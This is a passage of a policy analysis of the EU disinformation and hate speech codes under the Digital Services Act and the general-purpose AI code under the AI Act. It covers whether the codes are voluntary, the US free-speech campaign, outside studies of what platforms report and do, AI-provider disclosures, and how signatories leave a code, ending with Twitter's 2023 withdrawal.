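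Recognition did not depend on these recommendations. The Commission could have required the signatories to finish the indicators first, which would have given it some leverage. But it had already waited more than two and a half years for the conversion, and with a new US administration openly hostile to EU platform rules, another delay might have meant no recognised code.

Recognition took effect on 1 July 2025. The signatories had asked for that date, and the Commission said it would allow the code to be audited on the same schedule as the yearly DSA audit. Since then, the compliance officers whom very large platforms must employ under Article 41 have had to monitor the company's code commitments as well as its legal duties. The Commission and the Board must regularly evaluate whether the code achieves its objectives and publish their conclusions. If signatories systematically fail to comply,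 Article 45(4) lets the two bodies "invite" them to take the necessary action. The audit and compliance officer requirements apply only to signatories with a very large platform.

It is uncertain how closely the Board watches the code. EU DisinfoLab noted in July 2026 that the Board had not mentioned the code at its most recent meeting.

### The hate speech code, recognised three weeks earlier

The disinformation code was the second to gain this status. The first was a revised version of the 2016 code on illegal hate speech, now called the Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +, which the Commission and the Board recognised on 20 January 2025. The hate speech code went through the same procedure and has the same legal effect, but it is a very different kind of text.

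The hate speech code has five commitments, against 43 in the disinformation code, and one of them sets a numerical target. Monitoring organisations report suspected hate speech to the platforms over a period of up to six weeks each year, and each signatory has to review at least half of those reports within 24 hours. Anyone can tell whether a company met that target, but it measures only speed, so a platform could meet it by reviewing reports promptly and rejecting most of them. The Commission and the Board seem to have recognised this weakness. Their recommendations, listed in the European Commission's *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025), included publishing the outcome of the measures and data on how far illegal posts had spread before removal.

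The subject is also easier legally because the code covers content that is already illegal, such as public incitement to violence against people based on their race or religion. A platform that removes such content is acting on a law that an elected parliament has passed. People still disagree about exactly what the law prohibits, and a company in a hurry can misjudge it. But no statute sets out which lawful disinformation a company should act on.

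X and Snapchat are among the hate speech code's 12 signatories. X left the disinformation code in 2023, and Snapchat was not on that code's list of signatories in February 2025. Big platforms can therefore still stay out of a recognised code under the DSA. The two companies may have found the hate speech code easier to comply with because it is shorter and the DSA already imposes many of the same duties on handling reports of illegal content.

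### Recognition did not make the disinformation code mandatory

Some press coverage in February 2025 suggested that the code had stopped being voluntary. MLex's *Disinformation code to be integrated into EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) described the rules as "previously self-regulatory and voluntary". In *The EU’s Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Jahangir (2025) wrote that the move "transforms the Code from a voluntary agreement into a cornerstone of the DSA", but also quoted Stephan Mündges of the EFCSN saying that the code is voluntary.

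Mündges is right. Article 45 calls the codes voluntary, and recital 103 protects companies' freedom "to decide whether to participate". A signatory can leave by notifying the Task-force. King, O'Keeffe and English (2025), lawyers at the Irish firm A&L Goodbody, add in *EU’s Code of Conduct on Disinformation Integrated into DSA* that failing to comply with the code does not in itself infringe the DSA.

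A very large platform can still decide whether to make a commitment under a recognised code, such as giving researchers better access to its data. If it does, it must now let an independent auditor check whether it kept that commitment. Previously, the main evidence was the company's own report. The audit requirement also gives a cautious company a reason to commit to less.

Breaking a commitment under the code could still count against a platform in an Article 35 case. A company might tell the Commission in its yearly risk report that it relies mainly on the code's fact-checking measures to deal with election rumours. If an auditor then finds that it never carried them out, the company has no working measure against a risk it identified itself. It would be infringing Article 35, and much of the evidence would come from the code. The broken commitment would matter less if the platform had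 another measure that worked.

### "All but inescapable"

Legal scholars made a more careful version of the claim that the code is mandatory before the conversion. Vander Maelen and Griffin (2023), in *Twitter’s retreat from the Code of Practice on Disinformation*, asked whether a code is really voluntary in law when companies are more or less obliged to follow it in practice. Griffin (2024), in *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*, went further and argued that taking part is "all but inescapable" for very large platforms and that the DSA's talk of voluntary codes is "arguably disingenuous".

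She argues that Articles 34 and 35 are so vague that a platform can't easily tell what will count as an effective measure against a risk to "civic discourse", which gives it good reason to adopt whatever the regulator has already approved. Refusing is also risky, because under Recital 104 the Commission could take a platform's refusal of an invitation to join a code "without proper explanations" into account when deciding whether the platform broke the law. Under Article 75, a platform that has already infringed the DSA can offer to join a code as part of its plan to fix the problem. The Commission itself sends the invitations, helps to decide whether the code is good enough and judges the company afterwards.

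Officials have talked as if they agree. When Twitter left the disinformation code in May 2023, Věra Jourová said she knew it was voluntary, but that the company's "actions and compliance with EU law will be scrutinised vigorously and urgently". Griffin reads this as a sign that the Commission is open to treating failure to follow a code as a breach of Article 35. Jourová could also have meant only that the Commission would look harder at a company that had given up one way of showing its efforts. Either way, it is a threat of some kind, because an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins, and few companies can be sure of passing a test as loose as Article 35's.

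Recital 104 gives companies more room than this argument allows. A company's refusal matters only if the Commission had invited it to take part and it gave no proper explanation. Even then, officials "could" take the refusal into account but do not have to. A platform that writes a few serious pages on why its own system works better has given a proper explanation.

Companies' behaviour since then also counts against "inescapable". X stayed out, and the platforms that remained dropped almost a third of their measures just before the conversion. The Commission recognised the code anyway. Griffin was probably right that the law puts pressure on large platforms to remain signatories, and most have done so. But the pressure on what they promise has been much weaker, which is a large exception because the content of the promises is what affects users.

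This evidence doesn't resolve Griffin's other worry, which is about legitimacy. Platforms, trade groups and officials negotiated the details of the disinformation code, and no parliament voted on them. If the Commission uses those details to judge whether a company has broken a law that carries heavy fines, the negotiators have in effect written part of the law. Griffin still thinks codes are worth having, because the alternative is often to let each platform decide what a vague duty means.

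### Pressure on lawful speech

The free-speech objection builds on the objection that the codes aren't truly voluntary. Vander Maelen and Griffin, who broadly favour the codes, warn that officials could use the threat of DSA proceedings to push companies into "voluntarily" suppressing legal but politically controversial content. Users would then see a company enforcing its own terms of service and would have no official order to challenge in court.

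Most of the disinformation code does not concern lawful posts, but Measure 18.2 does. It calls for platforms to have policies that limit the spread of harmful false or misleading information, for example by "prohibiting, downranking, or not recommending" it. Each company writes its own policies, which must be proportionate and respect freedom of expression. The code does not require platforms to delete posts, though critics can fairly point out that officials who sit on the Task-force know which companies have strict policies.

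Critics can also point to the Commission's own conduct. Griffin notes that its first major guidance on reducing systemic risks was about Russian disinformation and indicated that platforms should remove more of it. In August 2024, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X, Breton publicly wrote to Musk to remind him of his duties under the DSA and warn about the spread of harmful content. The Commission said it had not agreed the timing or wording with Breton. The letter concerned the DSA and not the code, which X had already left, but it is a good example of what people fear, because a senior official with power over a company was writing to its owner about an upcoming political interview.

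### The US campaign and the Commission's reply

In the United States, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee say this fear is justified. *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, an interim report by the committee's staff from July 2025, argued that the DSA pushes companies to suppress lawful political speech. The staff reasoned that because platforms mostly apply one set of rules worldwide, European pressure also limits what Americans can say to each other. One of their examples was a Commission workshop exercise on illegal hate speech that used the sentence "we need to take back our country". In a second report, in February 2026, the staff reviewed ten years of contacts between platforms and the Commission and argued that the Commission had used the supposedly voluntary codes to put pressure on platforms. They cited internal company emails as evidence that company employees felt they had little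 choice about taking part.

Emails like these are useful evidence about whether companies felt free to refuse, but weaker evidence about the code's effect on speech, because a company can join reluctantly and then promise very little, as several platforms more or less did. To show that the disinformation code censored Americans, the committee would need cases in which a commitment led a platform to remove a lawful American post it would otherwise have left up. The committee's clearest examples of officials asking platforms to remove particular posts involve national authorities and the DSA's general mechanisms more than the code.

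In May 2025 US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would refuse visas to foreigners it considered responsible for censoring Americans. That December the State Department applied the policy to five people. One was Breton, who had left the Commission in 2024. Another was Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, a group that rates news sites for advertisers and has signed the disinformation code. The other three were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and the two leaders of HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. Neither the Center for Countering Digital Hate nor HateAid was on the code's list of signatories in February 2025.

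The pressure continued in 2026. In October, EU DisinfoLab held a large conference on disinformation in Vilnius, with a panel on the United States as a source of foreign information manipulation. The State Department called on EU governments and Canada to withdraw their support, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's open letter *Civil society calls on the European Parliament to condemn pressures on #Disinfo2026* (2026). Several sponsors removed their logos at the last minute, but the French government kept its sponsorship. The letter criticises the EU's diplomatic service, which has a seat on the disinformation code's Task-force, for giving in. Several signatories of the code signed the letter, including Democracy Reporting International and AI Forensics.

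The Commission has replied to the committee that nothing in the DSA requires a platform to remove lawful content. It also says that companies make nearly all moderation decisions themselves, under their own terms. It condemned the visa bans, asked the US government for an explanation and said that it would defend the EU's right to make its own rules. The Commission is right about what the DSA requires, but that does not answer the objection, which is about what companies do when they fear a regulator. It could answer the objection better by publishing records of its contacts with platforms about lawful content, so that outsiders could see what officials had asked for.

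The American measures are hard to defend on free-speech grounds. The Global Disinformation Index publishes ratings that advertisers can choose to use, and it has no power over anyone's posts. Even if the ratings are biased or careless, refusing their publisher a visa is itself a government penalty for lawful speech. The Vilnius conference was also an odd target for attack, because its organiser, EU DisinfoLab, thinks the disinformation code is too weak to hold platforms to anything and that a voluntary instrument can't fix problems rooted in their business models.

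The committee and EU DisinfoLab can both be partly right about the same system, because a vague duty leaves officials plenty of room to pressure a company in private while giving outsiders very little to hold it to in public. Clear targets like those in the hate speech code would help with both problems. For lawful speech, though, someone would first have to define the target, and a target for suppressing lawful posts would be worse than none.

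### How far the objections reach the GPAI code

On paper, declining to sign a code has greater legal consequences under the AI Act than under the DSA. Article 53(4) of the AI Act requires any provider that has neither joined a code nor complied with a harmonised standard to show another adequate way of complying. This duty is in the Act's operative text and applies regardless of how the company declined. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers to join a code, but the Act has no equivalent to the warning about unexplained refusals in recital 104 of the DSA.

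The complaint that the codes are not really voluntary is even weaker for the general-purpose AI code. Under the DSA, critics worry that a code will create obligations that the statute leaves vague. The AI Act's duties on documentation and copyright apply with or without the code, and signing changes only how a company proves compliance. Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature show that a large developer can refuse all or part of the code, although nobody yet knows how much extra trouble this will cause them. The complaint is stronger for the safety chapter, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk is nearly as open as Article 35 of the DSA, and the code's description of what a good company does could easily become what the Commission expects from everyone.

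Very little of the free-speech objection to the disinformation code applies to the general-purpose AI code. Its transparency and copyright chapters do not deal with what users may say, and the copyright dispute is between developers and rights holders. Critics of the safety chapter have mainly objected to its cost and scope.

The safety chapter does come close to regulating speech in one place. It lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess, meaning the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. Lawful election campaigns also try to persuade large numbers of people, so a regulator who disliked a party could, in principle, press a laboratory to make its model refuse to write that party's leaflets and call this risk reduction.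 The danger is small for now, because the code's definition is about strategic distortion on a large scale and does not mention any viewpoint, but civil-liberties groups have more reason to watch this part of the code than any other.

AI companies are more likely to face the free-speech dispute under the DSA. ChatGPT is now a very large search engine under that law, so the Commission could invite OpenAI to join the disinformation code, which it had not signed by February 2025. If OpenAI refused without a proper explanation, recital 104 would apply to it as it does to X. The dispute would then be about a chatbot's answers before an election, and OpenAI's signature on the GPAI code would not settle it.

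## What signatories report, and what outside checks have found

"Compliance" with a code can mean filing a complete report, doing what the company promised, or reducing disinformation. One promise is to check adverts for things like sham cancer cures. A platform meets its reporting duty if it publishes the number of adverts it blocked in each EU country. It has kept the promise only if it runs the checks it describes, and the checks have reduced disinformation only if fewer people see such adverts as a result.

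Reporting, conduct and effect are separate, and a platform can do well on one and badly on another. It might describe a weak policy in great detail, or run a good programme and hardly mention it. Researchers know most about the reports, because anyone can read them. They know less about what platforms do and very little about what effect it has.

### How complete the reports are

Signatories with a very large platform report every six months, and the others once a year. The first full set of reports from the big platforms came out in early 2023 and ran to 859 pages. In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) worked with a group of colleagues to score the six main chapters of these reports. For each measure, two coders independently checked whether the company had described what the code asked for and supplied usable figures. They gave a mark of 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good),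 and the two lead researchers settled disagreements.

| Company | Measures with gaps in the descriptions | Measures with gaps in the figures | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |

Twitter, which left the code that May, had filed a largely empty report and got the lowest mark throughout.

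The coders recorded a "gap" if a number was absent, if the company gave a total but no breakdown by country, or if it had used an unsuitable method. So the 65% for Meta doesn't mean that two-thirds of its figures were missing.

The individual answers reveal more than the averages. Asked about tools for media literacy, Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time. The only real-time source Google offered researchers studying YouTube was Google Trends, which shows what people search for but not which videos YouTube recommends or removes. LinkedIn estimated its fake followers by counting the fake accounts that had followed anyone, so an account that followed 500 pages counted once. TikTok reported fake accounts equal to 0.0067% of its monthly users, while Meta's estimate for its own platforms was around 5%, roughly 750 times as high. Either the two companies counted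 different things or TikTok missed nearly all of its fake accounts.

The chapter on helping researchers scored lowest, averaging 1.6. The chapter on political advertising scored highest, at 2.2, but three of the five companies had opted out of most of it because they ban political adverts. Mündges and Park did not test whether the bans worked, but they cite earlier research that found TikTok's enforcement insufficient.

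These marks assess only the reports, so a company could have earned a 3 for a full and clear answer that was untrue. Outsiders could not score promises to take part in the Task-force because they couldn't see its minutes. The companies were using the reporting template for the first time, and the study does not cover the second round of reports that September. Mündges has since spoken for the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), whose members have a stake in how platforms treat fact-checkers, but the reports are public, so others can repeat the scoring.

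In March 2026, signatories published their first reports since the code's recognition, covering July to December 2025. The Commission's notice, *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, lists chapters on the war in Ukraine and on elections, and data on how the platforms carried out their measures, but doesn't grade the reports. The outside studies described below all used earlier reports, so they can't show whether recognition has improved anything.

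Any repeat of the 2023 scoring will have to account for the measures that the platforms have since dropped. The chapter on fact-checkers averaged only 1.7, so a company that stopped reporting on it could raise its overall score without improving any of its answers.

### Whether companies did what they reported

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which belongs to the Task-force and receives EU money, tried to examine what signatories did as well as what they reported. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), its assessment of the reports for January to June 2024, covered seven services belonging to Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, and eight commitments on media literacy, labels, researchers and fact-checkers. Two reviewers worked on each service and compared the reported claims with outside sources where they could find any.

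That produced 32 grades, one for each company on each commitment. Four were "high", 16 "partial" and 12 "low". Microsoft got "low" on all eight commitments, though Botan and Meyer ask readers to bear in mind the particular risk profile of Bing and LinkedIn. Botan and Meyer call these grades "compliance", but the grades mostly reflect how complete and checkable the reports were. The results are also inconsistent on TikTok's media literacy work, which is graded "high" in the summary and "partial" in the detailed chapter.

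The more useful part is a survey EDMO ran between December 2024 and February 2025, which asked 91 experts in 25 countries who deal with the platforms what they had actually received. Their answers on researchers' access to data reversed the grades. TikTok's report got the only "high", because the company publishes its application process and the number of applicants from each country, but the experts rated its data access "poor". One researcher complained that TikTok's data did not match what they had collected from the site by other means. Meta's report got only "partial", but the experts rated its data access "excellent".

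In this case, therefore, a good report did not reliably indicate good access. The numbers are very small, though. Respondents mentioned 17 tools from Meta, two from TikTok and none from Microsoft, which was still rated "very poor" overall. If nobody in a small group of experts has used a tool, it may not exist, or they may just not have needed it.

In *Accountability in name only*, Botan (2026) compared the platforms' reports with answers from 41 fact-checkers in 21 countries, who had 50 agreements with platforms between them. EDMO's survey also had 41 responses on fact-checking and 50 agreements, so the article is almost certainly a closer reading of the same answers and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

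Thirty-six of the 50 agreements were with Facebook or Instagram. TikTok, Bing and Google Search had four each, YouTube two and LinkedIn none. Fact-checkers generally rated their work with Meta and Google as good or fair, and their work with TikTok as poor. One called Meta's programme outstanding but said yearly contracts made it hard to keep a team together. The most common complaint was that fact-checkers rarely learned whether their work had led to a label or made a post less visible. One said of the platforms' published data, "we can't verify that it is accurate".

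Botan concludes that the cooperation is "more performative than substantive". The survey supports a narrower claim, that fact-checkers can't see what happens to their work after they hand it over. Their complaints would be the same whether a platform used every fact-check without telling anyone or ignored them all.

The grades also depend on judgement. The 2025 assessment rated Google's cooperation with fact-checkers "high" and the 2026 article rated it "partial", although the notes explaining the two grades are nearly the same. Botan had added reports from early 2025, which may explain some of the change.

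Fact-checkers can, however, say whether they have an agreement with a platform. That makes EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) the most direct evidence on conduct, even though the network is an interested party. It represents more than 60 organisations, many of which would earn more if platforms kept their promises to pay for fact-checking. Its review covers the reports for the second half of 2024, and compares them with earlier ones:

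- **Microsoft** had cited a single agreement with the news agency AFP 41 times in its previous report, as if a subscription to AFP's fact-checks amounted to a programme in most of Europe. The new report named no fact-checking partner for Bing at all.
- **LinkedIn** relied on one partner, Reuters, for 21 languages. The number of posts its fact-checkers reviewed fell from 252 in the first report to 146 and then to 106.
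- **YouTube** had earlier listed agreements with "EU-based" fact-checkers that worked in countries such as Myanmar and Brazil. For late 2024, YouTube and Google Search simply wrote "not subscribed", although they had still been signed up to most of those measures at the time.
- **TikTok** listed its database of fact-checks as a tool for fact-checkers, who had no access to it.
- **Meta** had 29 partners covering every EU country except Malta, and EFCSN called its programme "best-in-class in many respects".

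These findings are hard to dismiss, because EFCSN has no obvious reason to praise Meta and criticise Microsoft except that Meta's programme was better. But they cover only one part of the code, since fact-checkers can't tell whether a platform removes fake accounts properly or checks the pages behind its adverts.

Platforms also publish figures that come close to measuring the effect of their warning labels. Facebook reported that people abandoned 47% of attempts to share a post after seeing a warning that fact-checkers had rated it false or misleading, and Instagram reported 46%. TikTok's figure for its "unverified" label was 32%, up from about 30% six months earlier. Some people also abandon a share when there is no warning, and nobody outside the companies knows how many, so outsiders can't work out the labels' effect from these figures. A platform could measure it by hiding the warning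 from a small random group of users and comparing the two rates. Google says it has run tests of this kind on its information panels, but Botan and Meyer found little in its report about whether users behaved differently.

### Whether advertising money left misinformation sites

The code's first chapter aims to stop advertising money from reaching people who spread disinformation. This chapter is easier to study from outside than most of the code because advertising leaves public records. Many websites publish a file listing the advertising networks, such as Google's, that may sell space on their pages, and the networks publish lists of approved sellers. If a site and a network list each other, they almost certainly have a business relationship.

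*Before & After* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) uses these files to compare December 2021, six months before companies signed the revised code, with January 2024. It starts from 2,469 sites that outside raters or earlier researchers had classed as sources of misinformation. Usable records from both dates were available for 461 of them.

Google had ended its direct relationship with 51% of the sites it worked with before, and Amazon with 37%, but six of the nine largest networks had dropped 5.4% or fewer. Most of the sites Google dropped had very few visitors. Among the least-visited fifth, 96% no longer had a contract with Google, while the number of the most popular sites with a Google contract had barely changed.

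The researchers then sent an automated browser to the sites, posing as users in Greece, the Netherlands and the United States. They found adverts on 392 sites. Google had placed adverts on 272 of those and Microsoft on 35, and both companies had signed the code. Adverts from 23 of the largest American companies appeared beside misinformation, probably without the companies knowing. Some of these adverts went to the simulated American users, whom the European code was not meant to protect.

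The comparison with 2021 can't separate the effect of the code from everything else that happened in those two years. Small websites lose readers and stop being worth serving for advertising networks, and the networks clean up old accounts. Russia's invasion of Ukraine put pressure on companies to stop funding propaganda, and the first DSA duties began in August 2023. The 2018 version of the code also already covered advertising, so 2021 was not a baseline without a code.

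A comparison group would help with most of these problems. Suppose Google had also dropped 45% of ordinary news sites of a similar size over the same two years. Whatever caused that drop would probably have affected the misinformation sites too, so the code or anything else aimed at misinformation could account for only about six of the 51 percentage points. If Google had dropped only 5% of the ordinary sites, the code or other such causes could account for 46 points.

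The study has no such group. The researchers say they didn't need one because they only wanted to know whether the change the code promised had happened. That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't support their conclusion that the code "has not made a significant impact", because the networks might have taken on more of these sites without the code.

Amazon dropped more than a third of its sites, although it was not among the code's signatories in February 2025. Microsoft, which had signed, was working with more of the popular misinformation sites than two years earlier. This mismatch between who signed and how the networks behaved is a mild reason to doubt that the code was the main cause of the drop. The finding about popular sites also needs some care, because the researchers sorted sites by their traffic in January 2024, and some might already have shrunk because they had lost advertising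 income.

Even so, in July 2024, two years after the signing, networks that had signed the code still approved more than one in three of the misinformation sites whose advertising files the researchers could read. A network could answer that some of those sites are unreliable but don't spread falsehoods deliberately, and the study didn't try to prove intent. But the networks clearly haven't kept their promise to cut off the money.

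### How much disinformation circulates

The structural indicators were meant to be the code's own measure of whether it was working. Under Commitment 41, they were due within nine months of signing, but the working group responsible for developing them missed the deadline.

Two early attempts show why measuring disinformation on platforms is difficult. In 2023 the company TrustLab ran a pilot in three countries that searched each platform for keywords linked to disinformation and counted how many of the results were false. This allowed a comparison between platforms, but people mostly see what a platform puts in their feed, and few search for false claims. EDMO proposed a much wider set of indicators, covering areas such as sources, audiences and advertising income, but Mündges and Park thought several were too vague to use.

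The most careful measurement so far comes from a research project called SIMODS, described in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026). In March and April 2025, the team collected posts from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. LinkedIn supplied random samples. On the other platforms, the team relied largely on searches, using about 100 keywords in each language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and local politics. They then drew 500 posts from each platform in each country, giving posts with more views a better chance of selection so that the sample would resemble what people had seen.

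Professional fact-checkers then labelled the posts. The researchers worked out prevalence, the share of misleading content, as:

prevalence = misleading posts ÷ (misleading + credible + unverifiable posts)

The share excludes posts about sport, recipes and other irrelevant subjects, so it is higher than it would be for the whole sample. On TikTok, for instance, it is 20% by this formula, but 11% when all the posts the fact-checkers labelled are counted.

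The estimate could be wrong for three reasons. A different random draw would have given slightly different posts, and other keywords would have found other posts. A junior fact-checker also labelled most posts alone, and the senior fact-checkers, who checked a fifth of the posts, sometimes disagreed with the labels. The team simulated all three sources of error together by repeatedly redrawing the keywords and posts and changing the labels as often as the senior fact-checkers had. The last column shows the range in which 95% of the results fell.

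| Platform | Covered by the disinformation code in early 2025? | Basic estimate | Range with all three sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Yes | 20.1% | 14.8–26.9% |
| Facebook | Yes | 11.9% | 12.0–16.0% |
| X | No | 8.7% | 6.6–13.6% |
| YouTube | Yes | 6.8% | 5.7–11.0% |
| Instagram | Yes | 6.7% | 6.2–9.0% |
| LinkedIn | Yes | 1.3% | 0.9–2.6% |

Facebook's basic estimate falls just outside its range because the senior fact-checkers found misleading posts that the junior ones had missed, and correcting for this pushed the estimate up.

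Keywords were the largest source of error. For TikTok in France, the basic estimate was 43%, but the full range was 22% to 52%. The researchers had keyword lists only for TikTok, X and YouTube. The ranges for Facebook and Instagram are narrower, but they leave out most of this error, so this doesn't mean those figures are more reliable.

X had left the code two years earlier, yet its share of misleading posts was lower than TikTok's and probably a little lower than Facebook's. This doesn't show that the code is useless or that leaving it does no harm, because the platforms differ in their users, formats and popular subjects, and TikTok's share might have been higher without the code. The measurement covers a single month and has no earlier baseline, so it is even weaker evidence of the code's effect than the advertising study.

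Regular measurement by the same method would at least reveal large trends. If TikTok's share fell by a fifth, from about 21% to 17%, the new figure would still lie inside the present range. Better data would narrow that range. The team had asked the platforms for data under the DSA, but only LinkedIn provided random samples, which remove the problem with keywords entirely. The other companies hold the information that would show most clearly whether their own measures work. Google deserves credit for helping to finance the fund that paid for this research, but a random sample from YouTube would have helped more.

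### What the platforms and the Commission say in defence

The Commission's case for the code is mostly about transparency. It points out that the reports give the public data on what platforms do, including during crises and elections, and that independent auditors now check the commitments. In making this case, the Commission does not claim that disinformation has fallen, and it would struggle to support that claim.

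The argument that the code improves transparency is stronger than critics allow, because much of the evidence against the platforms comes from their own reports. Without the code, EFCSN would not have known that LinkedIn's fact-checkers had reviewed 106 posts, and nobody could have asked why the number kept falling. A voluntary system that gets companies to publish embarrassing figures achieves something even if they don't act on them. But this works only while companies keep reporting, and Google stopped answering the questions about fact-checkers.

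Platforms mainly defend their efforts by citing their scale. Meta says of its fact-checking labels, "we know this program is working". In the second half of 2024, Facebook used about 150,000 fact-checks to label more than 27 million posts in the EU, or roughly 180 posts per fact-check. EFCSN adds that complaints about these decisions succeed far less often than complaints about most other kinds of demotion, which suggests that the labels are fairly accurate. By Google's own count, fact-checks appeared in its EU search results more than 120 million times every six months, until it announced in June 2025 that it was ending the feature. These figures don't show what share of misleading posts got a label, or how many people saw the posts before they were labelled.

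The companies also argue that some commitments don't suit their services. Google called the chapters on fact-checking and political advertising "not relevant, practicable or appropriate for its services". Microsoft said that Bing does not host users' posts and that the fact-checking measures were out of proportion to the risk on LinkedIn.

Microsoft has a point about LinkedIn, where the measured share of misleading posts was far lower than anywhere else. EFCSN replies that the code's preamble refers to relevance but not proportion, and cites a study that found manipulated content on LinkedIn went unnoticed because people trust the site. Both can be true, but it makes sense to spend less on fighting disinformation on a service that has little of it. That argument is much weaker for YouTube, where the share was several times LinkedIn's. A search engine or video site can also spread a false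 claim by recommending it, even if it didn't write the claim.

### What signatories of the GPAI code disclose

Outsiders have more reports under the disinformation code than they can easily check, but very few under the GPAI code. The GPAI code requires signatories to document a great deal, but most of it goes to the AI Office or stays in the company's files until the AI Office asks for it.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists what the AI Office can request, including a description of the model's architecture, its evaluation results and the safeguards in place. Companies that signed the safety chapter must also give the office their safety framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes. The code requires them to publish a summary only if doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive material.

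| Document | Who has to produce it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the training content | Every provider, by law | The public |
| Model documentation form | Signatories of the transparency chapter | The AI Office on request, and in part the businesses that build on the model |
| Safety framework | Signatories of the safety chapter | The AI Office in full, the public in summary |
| Report on each model's risks and safeguards | Signatories of the safety chapter | The AI Office in full, the public in summary |

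There are good reasons to keep some of this private. A full account of how a laboratory tests for help with biological weapons could be useful to someone who wants to build one, and no company wants to reveal its design to competitors. The AI Office can also demand evidence that no fact-checker could have got from Meta. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating the kind of scoring that Mündges and Park did. Other laws will fill part of the gap. California, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, whatever the European code says.

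The AI Office appears to read what signatories send it. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a discussion of "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor may be releasing an unsafe one. The AI Office told signatories that such clauses were only for exceptional circumstances and needed safeguards. It also went through the measure that lets copyright holders find out how a company's web crawlers work. This guidance is useful, but the public can't learn from it which companies had such clauses or whether they changed them.

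Researchers have therefore had to study the published documents. The training summary is the best test, because the law requires one from every provider of a new model and the AI Office supplies a six-page template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026. They found five, none from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the duty began. The AI Office could not yet fine anyone, and providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025. Even so, it was a poor start to providers' most visible duty. The result is weak evidence about the code itself, since signatories and non-signatories have the same duty.

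*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates developers on how much they disclose, found that signatories scored 11.2 points higher on average than non-signatories. Most of the gap came from what they disclose about how people use their models after release. The researchers didn't attribute the gap to the code, which came out halfway through their work and wasn't backed by fines. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. The researchers did note that Google had added harmful manipulation, one of the risks in the code, to its safety framework.

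A more recent study, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), counted 1,394 model descriptions that mentioned the AI Act on Hugging Face, a popular site for publishing models. In 1,128 of them, the mention was a short statement about compliance or who was responsible for it, with no explanation of how anyone had complied. Some owners said that the Act did not apply to them, partly because they had misunderstood it. Most people who upload models there have never signed the code, so these findings are evidence about habits in the wider field. The count would also miss a developer who published a good training summary without naming the Act.

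There is even less evidence of what companies actually do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared public documents from more than a dozen companies with a draft of the code's safety chapter, and found passages relevant to the chapter's measures. This helps show which ideas companies had already written down, but the paper states that it doesn't indicate legal compliance. A company can promise in its framework to test every model before release, but readers have no way to tell whether it did.

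In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, three civil-society groups argued that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to check details such as computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Under the disinformation code, fact-checkers could at least say that they had never heard from a supposed partner, but few outsiders can contradict a laboratory about its own tests.

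The GPAI code has no equivalent of structural indicators to measure its effect, even on paper. The nearest thing would be a count of serious incidents. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic that same month how many they had had and where these had affected the EU, so it evidently didn't have a full count of its own. Such a count would have the same weakness as the number of blocked adverts, because a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them.

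## Leaving a code, in whole or in part

Suppose a platform has promised to pay for fact-checking in every EU country and no longer wants to. It can leave the disinformation code altogether, which is called withdrawal. It can remain a signatory but remove that promise from its subscription document, which is called unsubscription, or it can keep the promise in the document and let its contracts with fact-checkers expire.

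The public usually hears about a withdrawal. An unsubscription is easier to miss, but it leaves a dated document that anyone can compare with the previous one. Non-performance is the hardest to establish, because the company is still on the list of signatories and somebody has to read its reports closely or ask the fact-checkers.

### The exit clauses

Under the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a signatory "may withdraw from the Code by notifying the Task-force", and the code stays in force among the remaining signatories. The signatory doesn't have to give reasons or advance notice, and nobody can refuse the withdrawal.

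Dropping a single measure takes more work than dropping all 128, which only requires a notice. Signatories can unsubscribe from measures that "cease to be relevant, pertinent and practicable for their services", but they have to discuss a draft with the Task-force, which includes fact-checkers and regulators, and state their reasons in the final version. They don't need the Task-force's consent.

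The words "cease to be" suggest that something should have changed since the company signed. Outsiders can therefore roughly judge an unsubscription by asking what had changed in the service, the law or the measure since 2022.

### Twitter's withdrawal

Twitter signed the revised code in June 2022, and Elon Musk bought the company that October. In early 2023, Twitter published its first report alongside the other large platforms. The Commission complained that the report contained too little data and nothing on work with fact-checkers.

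Twitter had not yet withdrawn from any of its commitments, so everything it had accepted the year before still applied. Outsiders could not tell from the report whether it had stopped countering disinformation or had only stopped reporting on its work. Musk had dismissed about half the staff within weeks of buying the company, and there may have been nobody left to fill in the template.

Twitter withdrew from the disinformation code in late May 2023. Thierry Breton announced the departure on Twitter, writing "You can run but you can't hide" and noting that the DSA's duties would apply from 25 August. Věra Jourová promised vigorous scrutiny, but neither she nor Breton could make the company stay or finish its reports.

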